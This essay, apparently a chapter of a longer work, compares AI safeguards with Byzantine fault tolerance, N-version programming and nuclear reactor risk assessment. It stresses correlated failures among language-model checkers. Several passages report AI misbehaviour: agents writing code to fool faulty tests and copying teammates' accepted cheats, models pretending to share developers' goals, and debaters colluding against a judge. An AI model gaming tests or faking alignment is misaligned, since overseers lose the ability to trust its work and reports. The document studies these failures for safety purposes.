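Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell each other what order they received, and each follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, each of the other two still has two correct copies of the order. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal and pass on his orders truthfully, so they all have the same three orders and make the same decision.

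Lamport and colleagues proved that tolerating f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 generals, and gave a method that works with that number. If 3f generals were enough, three generals could each simulate f of them and so tolerate one traitor, which is impossible. The method requires many messages. With three traitors among ten generals, the last of its four rounds takes 3,024.

The limit disappears if the generals can sign their messages with signatures nobody can forge, because a lieutenant then can't misreport an order. A simple calculation can serve as the signature if faulty parts only malfunction at random, but if a "malicious intelligence" controls them, signing becomes a cryptographic problem and the design depends on a hardness assumption.

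This fault model allows a faulty unit to do anything, so engineers don't have to predict its behaviour and the design covers failures that nobody has imagined. But the model caps the number of faulty units at f, and the theorem gives no guarantee if one more fails. Engineers have to choose f on other grounds, usually by estimating failure rates and assuming that units fail independently. For example, if four units each fail independently with probability 0.01, the chance that two or more fail is about 0.0006, and an engineer might accept that risk and plan for only one failure.

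### Faults that engineers took for a myth

Practising engineers were slow to take Byzantine faults seriously. According to a synopsis by RVS, a group of safety researchers in Germany, this may have been partly because the solutions needed so much computing power. Driscoll, Hall and colleagues wrote *The real Byzantine Generals* (2004) to dispel a common belief that the problem was a myth. They thought the belief might come from the talk of traitors and lies, which made the fault sound like something only people could cause.

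By then the faults had appeared in real systems. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, 2003) reported a series of incidents in the control system of a widely used type of airliner that nearly grounded the whole type. In experiments described in NASA's *Test Stories*, researchers bombarded a communication chip with heavy ions. The damaged chip sometimes sent its messages slightly too early. Chips with fast clocks accepted these messages and chips with slow clocks rejected them, which split the network into two groups that could not communicate with each other.

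The clearest case came in May 2008, while workers were fuelling a space shuttle for launch. One of its four main computers disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later a second computer disagreed with the rest, and during the investigation the last two disagreed with each other. All four computers were working correctly. The fault was a cracked diode in a unit that passed data to them. The crack weakened some of the electrical pulses, and because the computers' receivers differed slightly in sensitivity, the computers stopped detecting those pulses one after another.

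Lamport and colleagues had described almost this fault 26 years earlier, warning that a bad input unit could send a marginal signal that some computers would read as 0 and others as 1. The shuttle had four computers, the number needed to tolerate one fault under the 3f + 1 rule. NASA notes that this would have been enough to tolerate the diode fault if the software had handled disagreements correctly. The software's designers had a category for such errors, and an earlier laboratory test had produced a two-against-two split between the computers after a technician fitted the wrong resistors to a cable.

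This is good evidence for the engineering argument's first premise, that competent people design against failures before seeing them. Anyone could check the reasoning on paper, as with quantum attacks, because the fault model followed from how wires and receivers behave.

### Programs written separately

Redundancy works well against worn-out hardware because parts usually wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that the same conclusion does not follow for software design mistakes. Three copies of one program will make the same mistake on the same input, so a vote among them will not catch it.

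*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) made protection against Byzantine faults fast enough for practical use, partly because malicious attacks were becoming more common. But an attacker who finds a bug in one machine can use it against every machine that runs the same program, so their failures may not be independent. A commentary on the work, also titled *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), suggests writing the program in several different ways, so that one error affects no more than a third of the machines. It adds that this is hard and does not always work, because developers tend to make similar mistakes.

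In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from the same specification, and the programs vote on the output. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways used two to control signals. Some advocates argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and one suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

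Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared its 241 results per input with those of a trusted program.

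Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. A shared classroom doesn't explain the joint failures, because a program from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, when chance would have produced about two such failures.

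Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle at the middle point could be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was responsible for either mistake. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working independently make mistakes on the same parts.

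The experiment's designers acknowledged that it used one small problem and that most of the programmers had little professional experience. However, the version by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared faults with others. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the result so strongly that the researchers published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The researchers had claimed only that the method might be less reliable than calculations based on independence predicted, not that it was useless.

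In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. They used the original specification, five agent systems, models from several companies and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The main mistake was to draw a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contained them. Programs in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

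Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Ron and colleagues regard this as strong support for the method, and a two-thirds reduction is useful. But if the programs had failed independently at the same rates, each group would have averaged less than one failure, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the risk more than a hundredfold.

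### Seven hidden keys

Yudkowsky's dialogue for MIRI applies the point to security. His security expert asks why the programmer who hid the key to her password file does not encrypt that key too, hide the second key, and continue until there are seven. If a thief had a one in ten chance of finding each key and the chances were independent, he would find all seven only once in ten million attempts. But a thief who has found the first two has probably discovered a way to read the disk directly, and can find the other five in the same way. The extra code may also help him, because the bug that lets him in could be in the code that hides the fourth key.

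The expert gives a second example, in which an amateur invents twenty codes and applies them one after another, hoping that at least one will hold. She expects an NSA intern to break all of it in an afternoon. The codes are likely to share flaws because the same amateur, with the same gaps in understanding, designed them all. She accepts backup defences, but wants a main defence that should work by itself, with the others behind it in case the reasoning is wrong.

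### Language models that make the same mistakes

Developers often use other AI models to check an AI system's work. However, several studies have found that the errors of models from different companies overlap heavily.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models in one collection, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice. Among 349 models in another collection, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

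This makes AI models less reliable at checking one another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked wrong answers as correct wherever it would have made the same mistake, so it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company.

Other kinds of task show similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts of 568 events by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, whereas those between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that were wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent.

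Some of this agreement comes from the questions rather than the models, because a wrong option may be so tempting that almost anyone would choose it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends comparing each pair's agreement with how strongly the question attracts other models to the same mistake. The cause of the agreement makes little difference to a designer counting safeguards, though, because an error that fools every checker gets through either way.

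The most direct evidence about copies of one model comes from Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write programs for 224 problems, then let groups of three or five programs vote. They compared the resulting gain in reliability with the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. Groups drawn from different models achieved 44 percent of the expected gain. Groups of three programs from the same model achieved 27 percent, and groups of five achieved 24 percent. Giving a model differently worded instructions made almost no difference.

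The programs' failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values that a problem allowed, and safeguards matter most in unusual situations. The failures of strong models differed more from those of other models than the failures of weak models did, but Kim and colleagues found the opposite on multiple-choice questions. The two studies used different tasks and measures, and together they do not establish whether better models will be more independent checkers.

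All these studies concern unintentional mistakes on tasks with known answers. A model that hides bad intentions might fail in a different pattern, and nobody can estimate that pattern from law questions. The studies do show that coming from different companies or being written in different programming languages is poor evidence that two systems will fail independently.

### Alignment methods that share failures

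Developers also combine different methods of making one model safe. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines the idea, borrowed from fields such as nuclear power, that several imperfect layers of protection can together be very reliable. If ten layers each fail with probability 0.1, all ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, and one time in ten if they always fail together. If a tenth of each layer's failures come from a shared cause, as with the three computers, the chance that all ten fail is at least one in 100, which is a hundred million times higher than the independent figure.

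Dung and Mai compare seven alignment methods with seven general conditions under which a method might fail. One condition is that a model learns early in training to pretend to share its developers' goals. Another is that a model's abilities grow very quickly or reach an extreme level. A third is that judging an answer is nearly as hard as producing it.

Three of the cheapest methods share almost all these weaknesses. Developers can train a model on human ratings of its answers, train it on ratings from another AI that follows written rules, or use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. All three methods depend on a person or an AI recognising good answers, and they start from a model that has already learned most of its abilities. A model that can produce answers its judges approve of could therefore get past all three.

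Some other pairs of techniques have fewer failure modes in common. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's deceptions. In representation engineering, researchers identify patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. Dung and Mai think debate could catch a model that pretends to be aligned but might fail if both debaters worked together against the judge. They think representation engineering might miss a model that pretends to be aligned but could still work if AI systems colluded. Combining the two would cover most of the list, although debate has not yet been shown to work in practice.

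The comparison is presented as exploratory and rests on judgment rather than measured failures. Two methods that share a weakness will not necessarily fail at the same time. The comparison is still more informative than a count of layers, because it requires anyone adding a safeguard to say which failures the existing ones would miss.

### Failures that spread

The shared causes described so far were present before the system started running, but AI agents that work together can also pass failures to each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to write programs, but one of the tests for each program was faulty, and only code written to fool the test could pass it. Their instructions forbade writing such code.

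In an experiment by Vaid, 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. Other agents worked in teams and could read each other's earlier work. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94 percent also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. In these networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

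Copying at these rates would make a majority vote much less reliable. If three agents each cheated 7 percent of the time independently, a majority would cheat in about 1.4 percent of cases. If the others could see the first accepted cheat and copied it 94 percent of the time, a majority would cheat in close to 20 percent. This is only an illustration, since it combines rates from different experiments, but it shows how an agent's reliability when tested alone can be misleading.

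An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better than the reviewer's rejections. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12 percent with warnings and 30 percent without them. When the agents in the networks moved to a second problem, none of them cheated.

The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a developer can't safely assume that any company's models are immune. The experimenters planted the first cheat in most cases, and every task involved the same kind of faulty test, so it remains unclear how often such outbreaks start by themselves in ordinary use.

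### How many copies can fail at once

Suppose a developer replaces the ten clever people in Shlegeris's example with ten copies of one model, which check another AI's proposed actions. Under the Byzantine result, the copies could reach a sound agreement as long as no more than three were faulty, however those three behaved. But the developer has no reason to assume that at most three will be faulty, because all ten copies have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. If training gave one copy a bad goal or a blind spot for some kind of trap, it gave the same one to the other nine.

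A lower cap is reasonable for some faults. The copies can run on different machines, which seldom break down together. Their answers also vary at random, so a mistake that each copy makes one time in ten will rarely appear in most of them at once. This is probably why voting among programs from a single model achieved a quarter of the possible improvement instead of none. For faults that training put into the weights, the developer can defend only a cap of ten, which counts all the copies as one safeguard.

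Using different models would justify a lower number, but nobody can yet say how much lower. Measuring the reduction is limited in the same way as other tests of rare failures. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours, which would meet the airliner standard of one failure in a billion. Checking this directly would require running the pair for billions of hours. For this reason, Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments could not justify assuming independence between separately written programs when the required reliability was extremely high.

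Engineers can reduce how much they depend on the assumption that failures are independent. The Swedish railway system turned its signals red whenever its two programs disagreed, so a dangerous error got through only if both programs made it. An AI developer could likewise block any action that even one checker flags. This would also block many harmless actions, and it would not help against a trap that every checker misses.

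Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for ways their parts could fail together and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the parts fail differently. For the ten copies, this would mean replacing some with safeguards that do not depend on the same model's judgment, such as human reviewers or limits on which computers the AI can reach.

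## Nuclear reactor safety before and after its accidents

Nuclear engineers began looking for ways their safeguards could fail together before anyone had run a power reactor long enough to see this happen. They knew from physics what the main danger was. In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release heat and more neutrons, and these split further atoms. Control rods can stop this chain reaction in seconds by absorbing neutrons. But the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep producing heat afterward, at first about 6 percent of the heat the reactor produces at full power. If the cooling water runs out, that is enough to melt the core.

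### Choosing accidents in advance

The first American safety measure was distance. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted nuclear power and regulated it, set up a committee of outside experts, led by the physicist Edward Teller. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, a history published by the AEC's successor, gives the formula the committee used to decide how far away people should live:

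distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

A reactor at Hanford, the site in Washington State that made plutonium for weapons, ran at 250,000 kilowatts and so needed an exclusion radius of five miles. The committee said it wanted such a large distance because it knew so little. But the exclusion zones extended beyond even the huge Hanford site, and a modern reactor that produces 3 million kilowatts of heat would need a radius of 17 miles. The committee then asked General Electric, which ran Hanford, for "foolproof" safety devices, but the company never found any.

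Early reactor designers worked from a list of design-basis accidents, which are accidents that a reactor must by rule be able to withstand. The list included a loss of outside electricity, the failure of a major pump and the sudden break of a large cooling pipe. It left out a meteor strike, which was possible but nobody considered credible. The designers had no way to calculate probabilities, so they used engineering judgment to decide which accidents were credible.

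American rules also require designers to assume that one other thing goes wrong at the same time. Under this single-failure rule, a safety system must still do its job if any one of its components fails. If a pipe breaks and one emergency pump doesn't start, another pump must be able to cool the core. Several failures with one cause count as a single failure, so the rule covers them if the designers have thought of the cause.

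Defence in depth means providing successive safeguards, each meant to work if the ones before it fail. Ceramic fuel pellets hold most of the radioactive material, and sealed metal tubes surround the pellets. A steel vessel and its pipes enclose the tubes, and in most designs a thick containment building encloses the vessel. Emergency plans for the surrounding area assume that all these barriers have failed.

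Applying these rules took a list of possible accidents, but nobody had to have seen one happen. A plant could meet every rule and still be unprepared for an accident that wasn't on the list.

### What engineers managed to test

Reactor engineers could test more accident behavior than comparisons with AI sometimes suggest. In 1953 and 1954, researchers from Argonne National Laboratory repeatedly pulled control rods out of BORAX-I, a small reactor in the Idaho desert, to see what a runaway chain reaction would do. Each time, the water boiled and the reaction stopped by itself because it needed liquid water to continue. This confirmed that boiling shuts down this kind of reactor. In July 1954 they ejected a rod fast enough to destroy the reactor, and the explosion was considerably more violent than they had calculated.

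Emergency cooling was harder to test. If a large pipe breaks, the water in the reactor flashes to steam and rushes out, and the emergency system has to get new water to the core within a minute or two. In 1970 and 1971, engineers in Idaho tested this on a model with a vessel nine inches across and electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. The escaping steam pushed back the emergency water, and about 90 percent of that water left through the break without reaching the core.

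Supporters of the system argued that the model was too small and too unlike a real reactor to prove anything. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that campaigns on nuclear safety, replied that utilities were already building large plants that depended on the system. The AEC held hearings from 1972 into 1973, then tightened the rules, although the scientific dispute remained unsettled. Designers' calculations now had to show that the fuel's metal tubes would stay below about 1,200°C, and had to assume that the emergency water injected during the first rush of steam was lost.

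A better test did not come until December 1978, at the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT), a working reactor in Idaho with about a sixtieth of the power of a large commercial one. Its operators simulated a large pipe break while the core was running. The emergency water reached the core, and the fuel stayed cooler than the official calculations had predicted. The experiments continued until 1985, when researchers deliberately let some of the fuel melt. In 1988 American regulators began to accept more realistic calculations, provided designers accounted for the uncertainty in them.

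The cooling dispute is a partial counterexample to Herley's complaint that precautions accumulate because evidence can never remove them. Regulators made a pessimistic assumption because a small experiment had gone badly, and relaxed it after larger experiments went well. But this took 17 years, and dozens of large plants were running before the first nuclear test at LOFT.

### Putting numbers on accidents

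These tests covered one accident at a time. To estimate how likely a plant was to have any serious accident, engineers needed to combine many possible failures. A statistician at General Electric proposed the basic method in 1953, which was to treat a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimate the chance of each, and combine them. The company gave up on getting realistic results after eight months because its staff could not imagine all the paths to failure. Its statisticians and engineers also didn't know each other's fields.

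The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published its first major study of accidents in 1957. It estimated the damage from a worst-case accident, but the AEC could not determine how likely one was. Bartel reports that some experts refused to give a probability because doing so would suggest it was knowable. A 1965 update estimated even worse damage because reactors had grown. Hoping to put this in context, the AEC hired a contractor to estimate the probability, and received figures between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per year. At the lower probability, a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The AEC recognised that the contractor had not accounted for failures with a common cause, and it did not publish the update.

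In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel asked to see it. The AEC refused but promised a new study. It chose Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, to lead it, and he warned that the data might be too poor for accurate results. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the AEC adviser who recruited him wondered whether they dared to attempt the study before they knew how to do it, but they decided to learn by trying.

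The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also known as WASH-1400, was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear plant. Such an assessment estimates the chance of an accident by combining the rates of the failures that lead to it. Analysts draw an event tree, which starts with something going wrong and branches each time a safeguard works or fails. They then trace the possible causes of each safeguard failure with a fault tree, which starts from the failure and works backwards.

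Suppose a plant has a small leak of cooling water on average once every 1,000 years of operation. Emergency cooling fails in one of every 100 leaks, and the core then melts. The containment building fails in one of every ten meltdowns. (These figures are invented.) The event tree has three endings: emergency cooling works, the core melts but containment holds, or the core melts and containment fails.

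| After the leak | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling works | 0.001 × 0.99 | 0.00099 |
| The core melts and the containment holds | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.000009 |
| The core melts and radiation escapes | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.000001 |

The core melts once in 100,000 years, and a large amount of radiation escapes once in a million years. The one-in-100 chance that emergency cooling fails comes from a fault tree. Suppose there are two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails 5 percent of the time. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Both pumps also depend on a single valve, which workers leave closed by mistake with a probability of 0.0075. Adding the two probabilities gives about 0.01. The valve accounts for three-quarters of that risk, so a third pump would help much less than a second valve.

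Operators can also use a plant's risk model to judge how serious a newly discovered fault is. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives the example of a plant with two emergency pumps. If one pump had been broken for months, emergency cooling would have had a failure probability of about 0.057 during that time, and the risk of a core meltdown would have been nearly six times the previous estimate.

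Rasmussen's team of more than 50 people studied two American plants, one of each main type. They estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, more often than most experts had assumed, but that most such accidents would do less harm than expected. They also found that small leaks contributed more to the risk than the accident engineers had focused on, the sudden break of the largest pipe, which was the most severe of the design-basis accidents.

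The largest pipe break was the worst case for a reactor only in how fast the water escaped, so designing for it did not cover every smaller leak. In cryptography, Shlegeris argued, a solution to the worst case does cover every milder one. A large break empties the vessel quickly and lets the pressure drop, so low-pressure pumps can refill it. With a small leak, the pressure may stay too high for those pumps, and the accident can last for hours, which gives people more time to make mistakes that worsen it.

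A panel under the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study in 1978. It praised the methods and strongly supported their use, but found that the study had understated its uncertainties and had not dealt properly with fires, earthquakes and human error. The public summary had also claimed far more than the analysis supported. The AEC's head had told Congress that a major accident was as unlikely as drawing four of a kind twice in poker, although poker odds are known exactly and the reactor odds were rough guesses. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation from the AEC, withdrew its endorsement of the summary. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) says that this seemed to end the study's influence until a major accident revived it.

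### What the accidents revealed

That accident happened two months later, on 28 March 1979, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The pumps that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling water stopped, and backup pumps could not help because workers had left valves closed after maintenance. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened, but it stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed. The emergency pumps started as designed, but the operators believed the reactor had too much water and cut the flow. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation reached the public.

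The accident was a small leak of the kind the Reactor Safety Study had singled out. The study's weakness was its treatment of the operators. In the illustration above, suppose they wrongly turn off the pumps one time in ten. Emergency cooling then fails with a probability of about 0.11, and the core melts eleven times as often as the original calculation predicted, even though the equipment is as reliable as before.

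In 1977 the same kind of valve had already stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut the flow of emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power, so no harm followed. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged his colleagues to warn other plants, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, the reactor design itself was dangerous. Boiling water slows the chain reaction in a reactor like BORAX-I, but in the Chernobyl type it sped the reaction up at low power. The ends of the control rods were made of graphite, so pushing the rods in could briefly increase the power before reducing it. On 26 April 1986 the operators had disabled several protections to run a safety test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. When they pressed the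 emergency shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded. The reactor had no Western-style containment building.

Soviet engineers had seen the problem with Chernobyl's control rods at another plant in 1983. Existing science was enough to predict the accident, but the operators had not been told how dangerous the reactor could be in the state they had put it in. An event tree would have helped little if it assumed that the emergency button would shut the reactor down.

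The third accident began on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and the diesel generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site, which its owners had designed for a wave of about 6 metres. Most of the generators and much of the equipment that distributed their power were low in the buildings, and the water disabled nearly all of it. Three cores melted over the next few days.

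Rasmussen's team had identified a complete loss of power as an important way for a core to melt, and one of the two plants they studied was closely related in design to the reactors at Fukushima. This kind of accident had therefore been described 36 years before it happened there. The mistakes were underestimating the height of the wave and treating generators as independent when the same water could reach them. In 2008 the owners calculated that a wave could exceed 15 metres, but they had not built anything to stop it before the accident.

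In Bartel's history, Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis panel, says that 40 years of hindsight revealed no important accident sequence that the Reactor Safety Study missed, and that its estimates of accident frequency were more or less right. Missing no important sequence is a considerable achievement for a study finished before any of the three accidents, and it supports the view that experts can work out in advance how a complex system might fail. But listing an accident did not ensure that anyone prevented it, and Budnitz's claim about the frequencies is harder to check.

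By 2026 the world's power reactors had run for more than 20,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate of one melted core per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of accidents would be about one. There have been three, which melted five cores, three of them at Fukushima. If accidents happened independently at the predicted rate, the chance of three or more would be about 8 percent. Excluding Chernobyl, which had little in common with the American plants in the study, leaves two accidents, and the chance of two or more would be about 26 percent. The record suggests the estimate was too low for the world as a whole, but doesn't refute it.

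The estimated meltdown rate depends heavily on what is counted. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, cites two estimates from around the time of Fukushima: one serious meltdown every 3,000 reactor-years, and one every 1,300 to 3,600. Including more recent years without a meltdown lowers the rate to about one melted core per 4,000 reactor-years, or one accident per 7,000. These figures leave out smaller accidents, such as the 1966 partial meltdown at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit.

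The Union of Concerned Scientists has complained that plant risk studies consider damage to the core but ignore the used fuel stored in pools nearby, which could also release a great deal of radiation. Even an accurate estimate of core damage can therefore leave out part of the risk to the public. The group added that the NRC required owners to calculate accident probabilities without setting minimum standards for the calculations.

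### Why airliners have a better record

Downer, a sociologist of technology, asks why airliners meet extremely high safety targets when reactors apparently do not. Regulators seem to assess both in the same way, by testing the parts and then using models to combine the results into a failure rate too low to test directly. Both steps depend on judgments about whether the tests and models resemble real use. For example, testers certify an engine by firing birds into it from a cannon, and experts have argued for years about which birds to use, how many and at what speed. Having two engines also helps less than it seems to, because birds fly in flocks and one flock can hit both engines.

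Predictions that a new airliner will be as safe as regulators require usually turn out to be right, though on this reasoning nobody should be able to make them reliably. Downer cites a calculation that someone who took a random airline flight every day would have to fly for 19,000 years before their chance of dying in a crash passed 50%.

His explanation is that regulators don't really rely on the tests and models. A new airliner is a slightly changed version of older ones that have flown for millions of hours, so its safety record is largely known before it takes off. Manufacturers adopt new technology slowly, and waited until military aircraft had used computerised controls and composite materials for decades before putting them into airliners. They also study every accident closely. Two Comet airliners broke up in the 1950s because cracks had formed at the corners of their windows. Pressure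 tests had failed to reveal the problem, and airliners have had rounded windows ever since. These lessons are so specific that they stay useful only if the design doesn't change much.

Downer uses Concorde as a test case. It flew more than twice as fast as other airliners and needed new wings, new alloys and new landing gear. Regulators approved it, but its one fatal crash in 27 years came in only about 50,000 flights, a crash rate at least ten times that of ordinary airliners.

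Reactors, like Concorde, have too short an operating record to demonstrate their reliability. About 400 existed in 2011, in several basic types and many versions, and builders adapted even similar plants to local conditions. Downer calculates that even if all 400 had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, their record would still be about ten times too short to demonstrate the reliability that regulators require. Reactor engineers therefore have to rely on tests and models, whereas aviation engineers only appear to. Downer concludes that nobody can know how reliable reactors are and that they are probably less reliable than the calculations suggest. He also argues that low accident estimates discouraged planning for large accidents, because disasters that official figures treated as almost impossible did not seem worth preparing for.

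According to Downer, the nuclear industry usually answers that past accidents involved different designs or conditions and therefore reveal little about other plants. He makes the strong counterargument that, by the same reasoning, one plant's accident-free years are not evidence that a plant with a different design or conditions is safe.

Another answer to Downer is that nuclear engineers do learn from experience. Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety specialist quoted by the AI Now Institute, says nuclear energy is safe because people spend a lot of time on licensing and on understanding what went wrong before. After Three Mile Island, American utilities set up an organisation to share reports of equipment failures and mistakes. Had it existed earlier, it might have passed on the warning from Davis-Besse. France also built 34 reactors to nearly the same design, which is closer to the practice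 in aviation. This answers Downer's point about learning better than his point about prediction. Even 34 reactors running for 40 years accumulate fewer than 1,400 reactor-years, enough to find many faults but far too few to confirm a rate of one in 20,000 reactor-years.

Guerra's answer also depends on the industry not rushing. Guerra and Khlaaf warn that AI companies are pressing for faster nuclear construction to power their data centres, although a nuclear project often takes ten to twenty years.

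If Downer is right, LeCun's account of how airliners became safe is more accurate than Russell's. The regulator's approval is reliable because decades of trial and repair came first. But this means that aviation's record does not justify the same confidence in other technologies. AI models accumulate operating experience much faster than reactors, with billions of uses a year, yet developers replace them within months with models that have new abilities. The old model's record applies to the new one only as far as the two are alike.

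### An attacker defined by rule

The risk studies treat failures as chance events, which makes them unsuitable for assessing sabotage. A saboteur can use a fault tree to choose targets, and in the illustration he would need to close only one valve rather than wait for two pumps to break down together.

The NRC therefore uses a different method for attackers. Its design-basis threat describes the attack that a plant's owner must be able to defeat. The public version describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill and die and know which equipment to destroy. They may split into several groups and carry automatic weapons and explosives. They may have help from an employee, who could supply information or take part in the attack. The public version also covers vehicle bombs on land and water, and cyberattacks. The number of attackers and the details of their weapons are secret.

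Like NIST's description of a quantum attacker, this is an adversary model. The NRC can test a plant against it by having mock attackers try to reach the vital equipment while the guards try to stop them. Such exercises in the 1990s exposed serious weaknesses at nearly half of the American plants tested.

Some of the model's limits reflect who is responsible for defending a plant rather than what real attackers can do. Since 1967, American rules have not required plant owners to defend against an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign army, because that is the government's job. The design-basis threat is the largest attack that a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defeat. The NRC added vehicle bombs to it in 1994, in response to an intruder driving through the gates of Three Mile Island and the terrorist bombing of the World Trade Center. It strengthened the requirements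 again after the attacks of 11 September 2001 but decided not to make guards responsible for stopping a hijacked airliner. It later required the designers of new reactors to consider such a crash.

Regulators could draw these lines because other institutions, such as armies, air forces and airport security, could deal with the threats that lay beyond them. A worst-case alignment researcher who leaves out an AI system's most dangerous abilities would need to identify someone else who could handle them.

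### Carrying risk assessment over to AI

Several groups have tried to adapt the reactor engineers' methods to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a workbook for examining an AI system's abilities, its knowledge, its access to tools and other resources, and the parts of society it could affect. The assessor traces how each might lead to harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm, then produces a report card that lists the estimated risks and the assumptions behind each one.

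The estimates are broad ranges, usually a factor of ten wide, because AI has no long record of failures from which to calculate exact figures. Using ranges is sensible, but the uncertainty grows quickly when an assessor combines several steps. If each of three steps has a probability between one in 100 and one in ten, the chance of all three is between one in a million and one in 1,000.

Wisakanto and colleagues explain why the ordinary method of assessing risk does not work for AI systems. An analyst can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and lines, measure how often each fails and combine the results, but nobody can yet divide a large neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also find new ways to fail while pursuing its objective, so an analyst cannot measure its failure rate once and treat it as fixed. They compare assessing such a system to modelling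 a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

A workshop of 22 experts reached a similar view the following year. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that European guidance tells developers of the most advanced models to assess risks with "state of the art" methods but does not define them, and that experts do not agree on which methods qualify. The paper compares two proposals. One is to build detailed scenarios, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack, and estimate the likelihood and harm of each. The other is to use Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it, to help set limits on acceptable risk. A network can show that a later stage of an attack is possible only if the earlier ones succeed, and analysts can update it as test results arrive.

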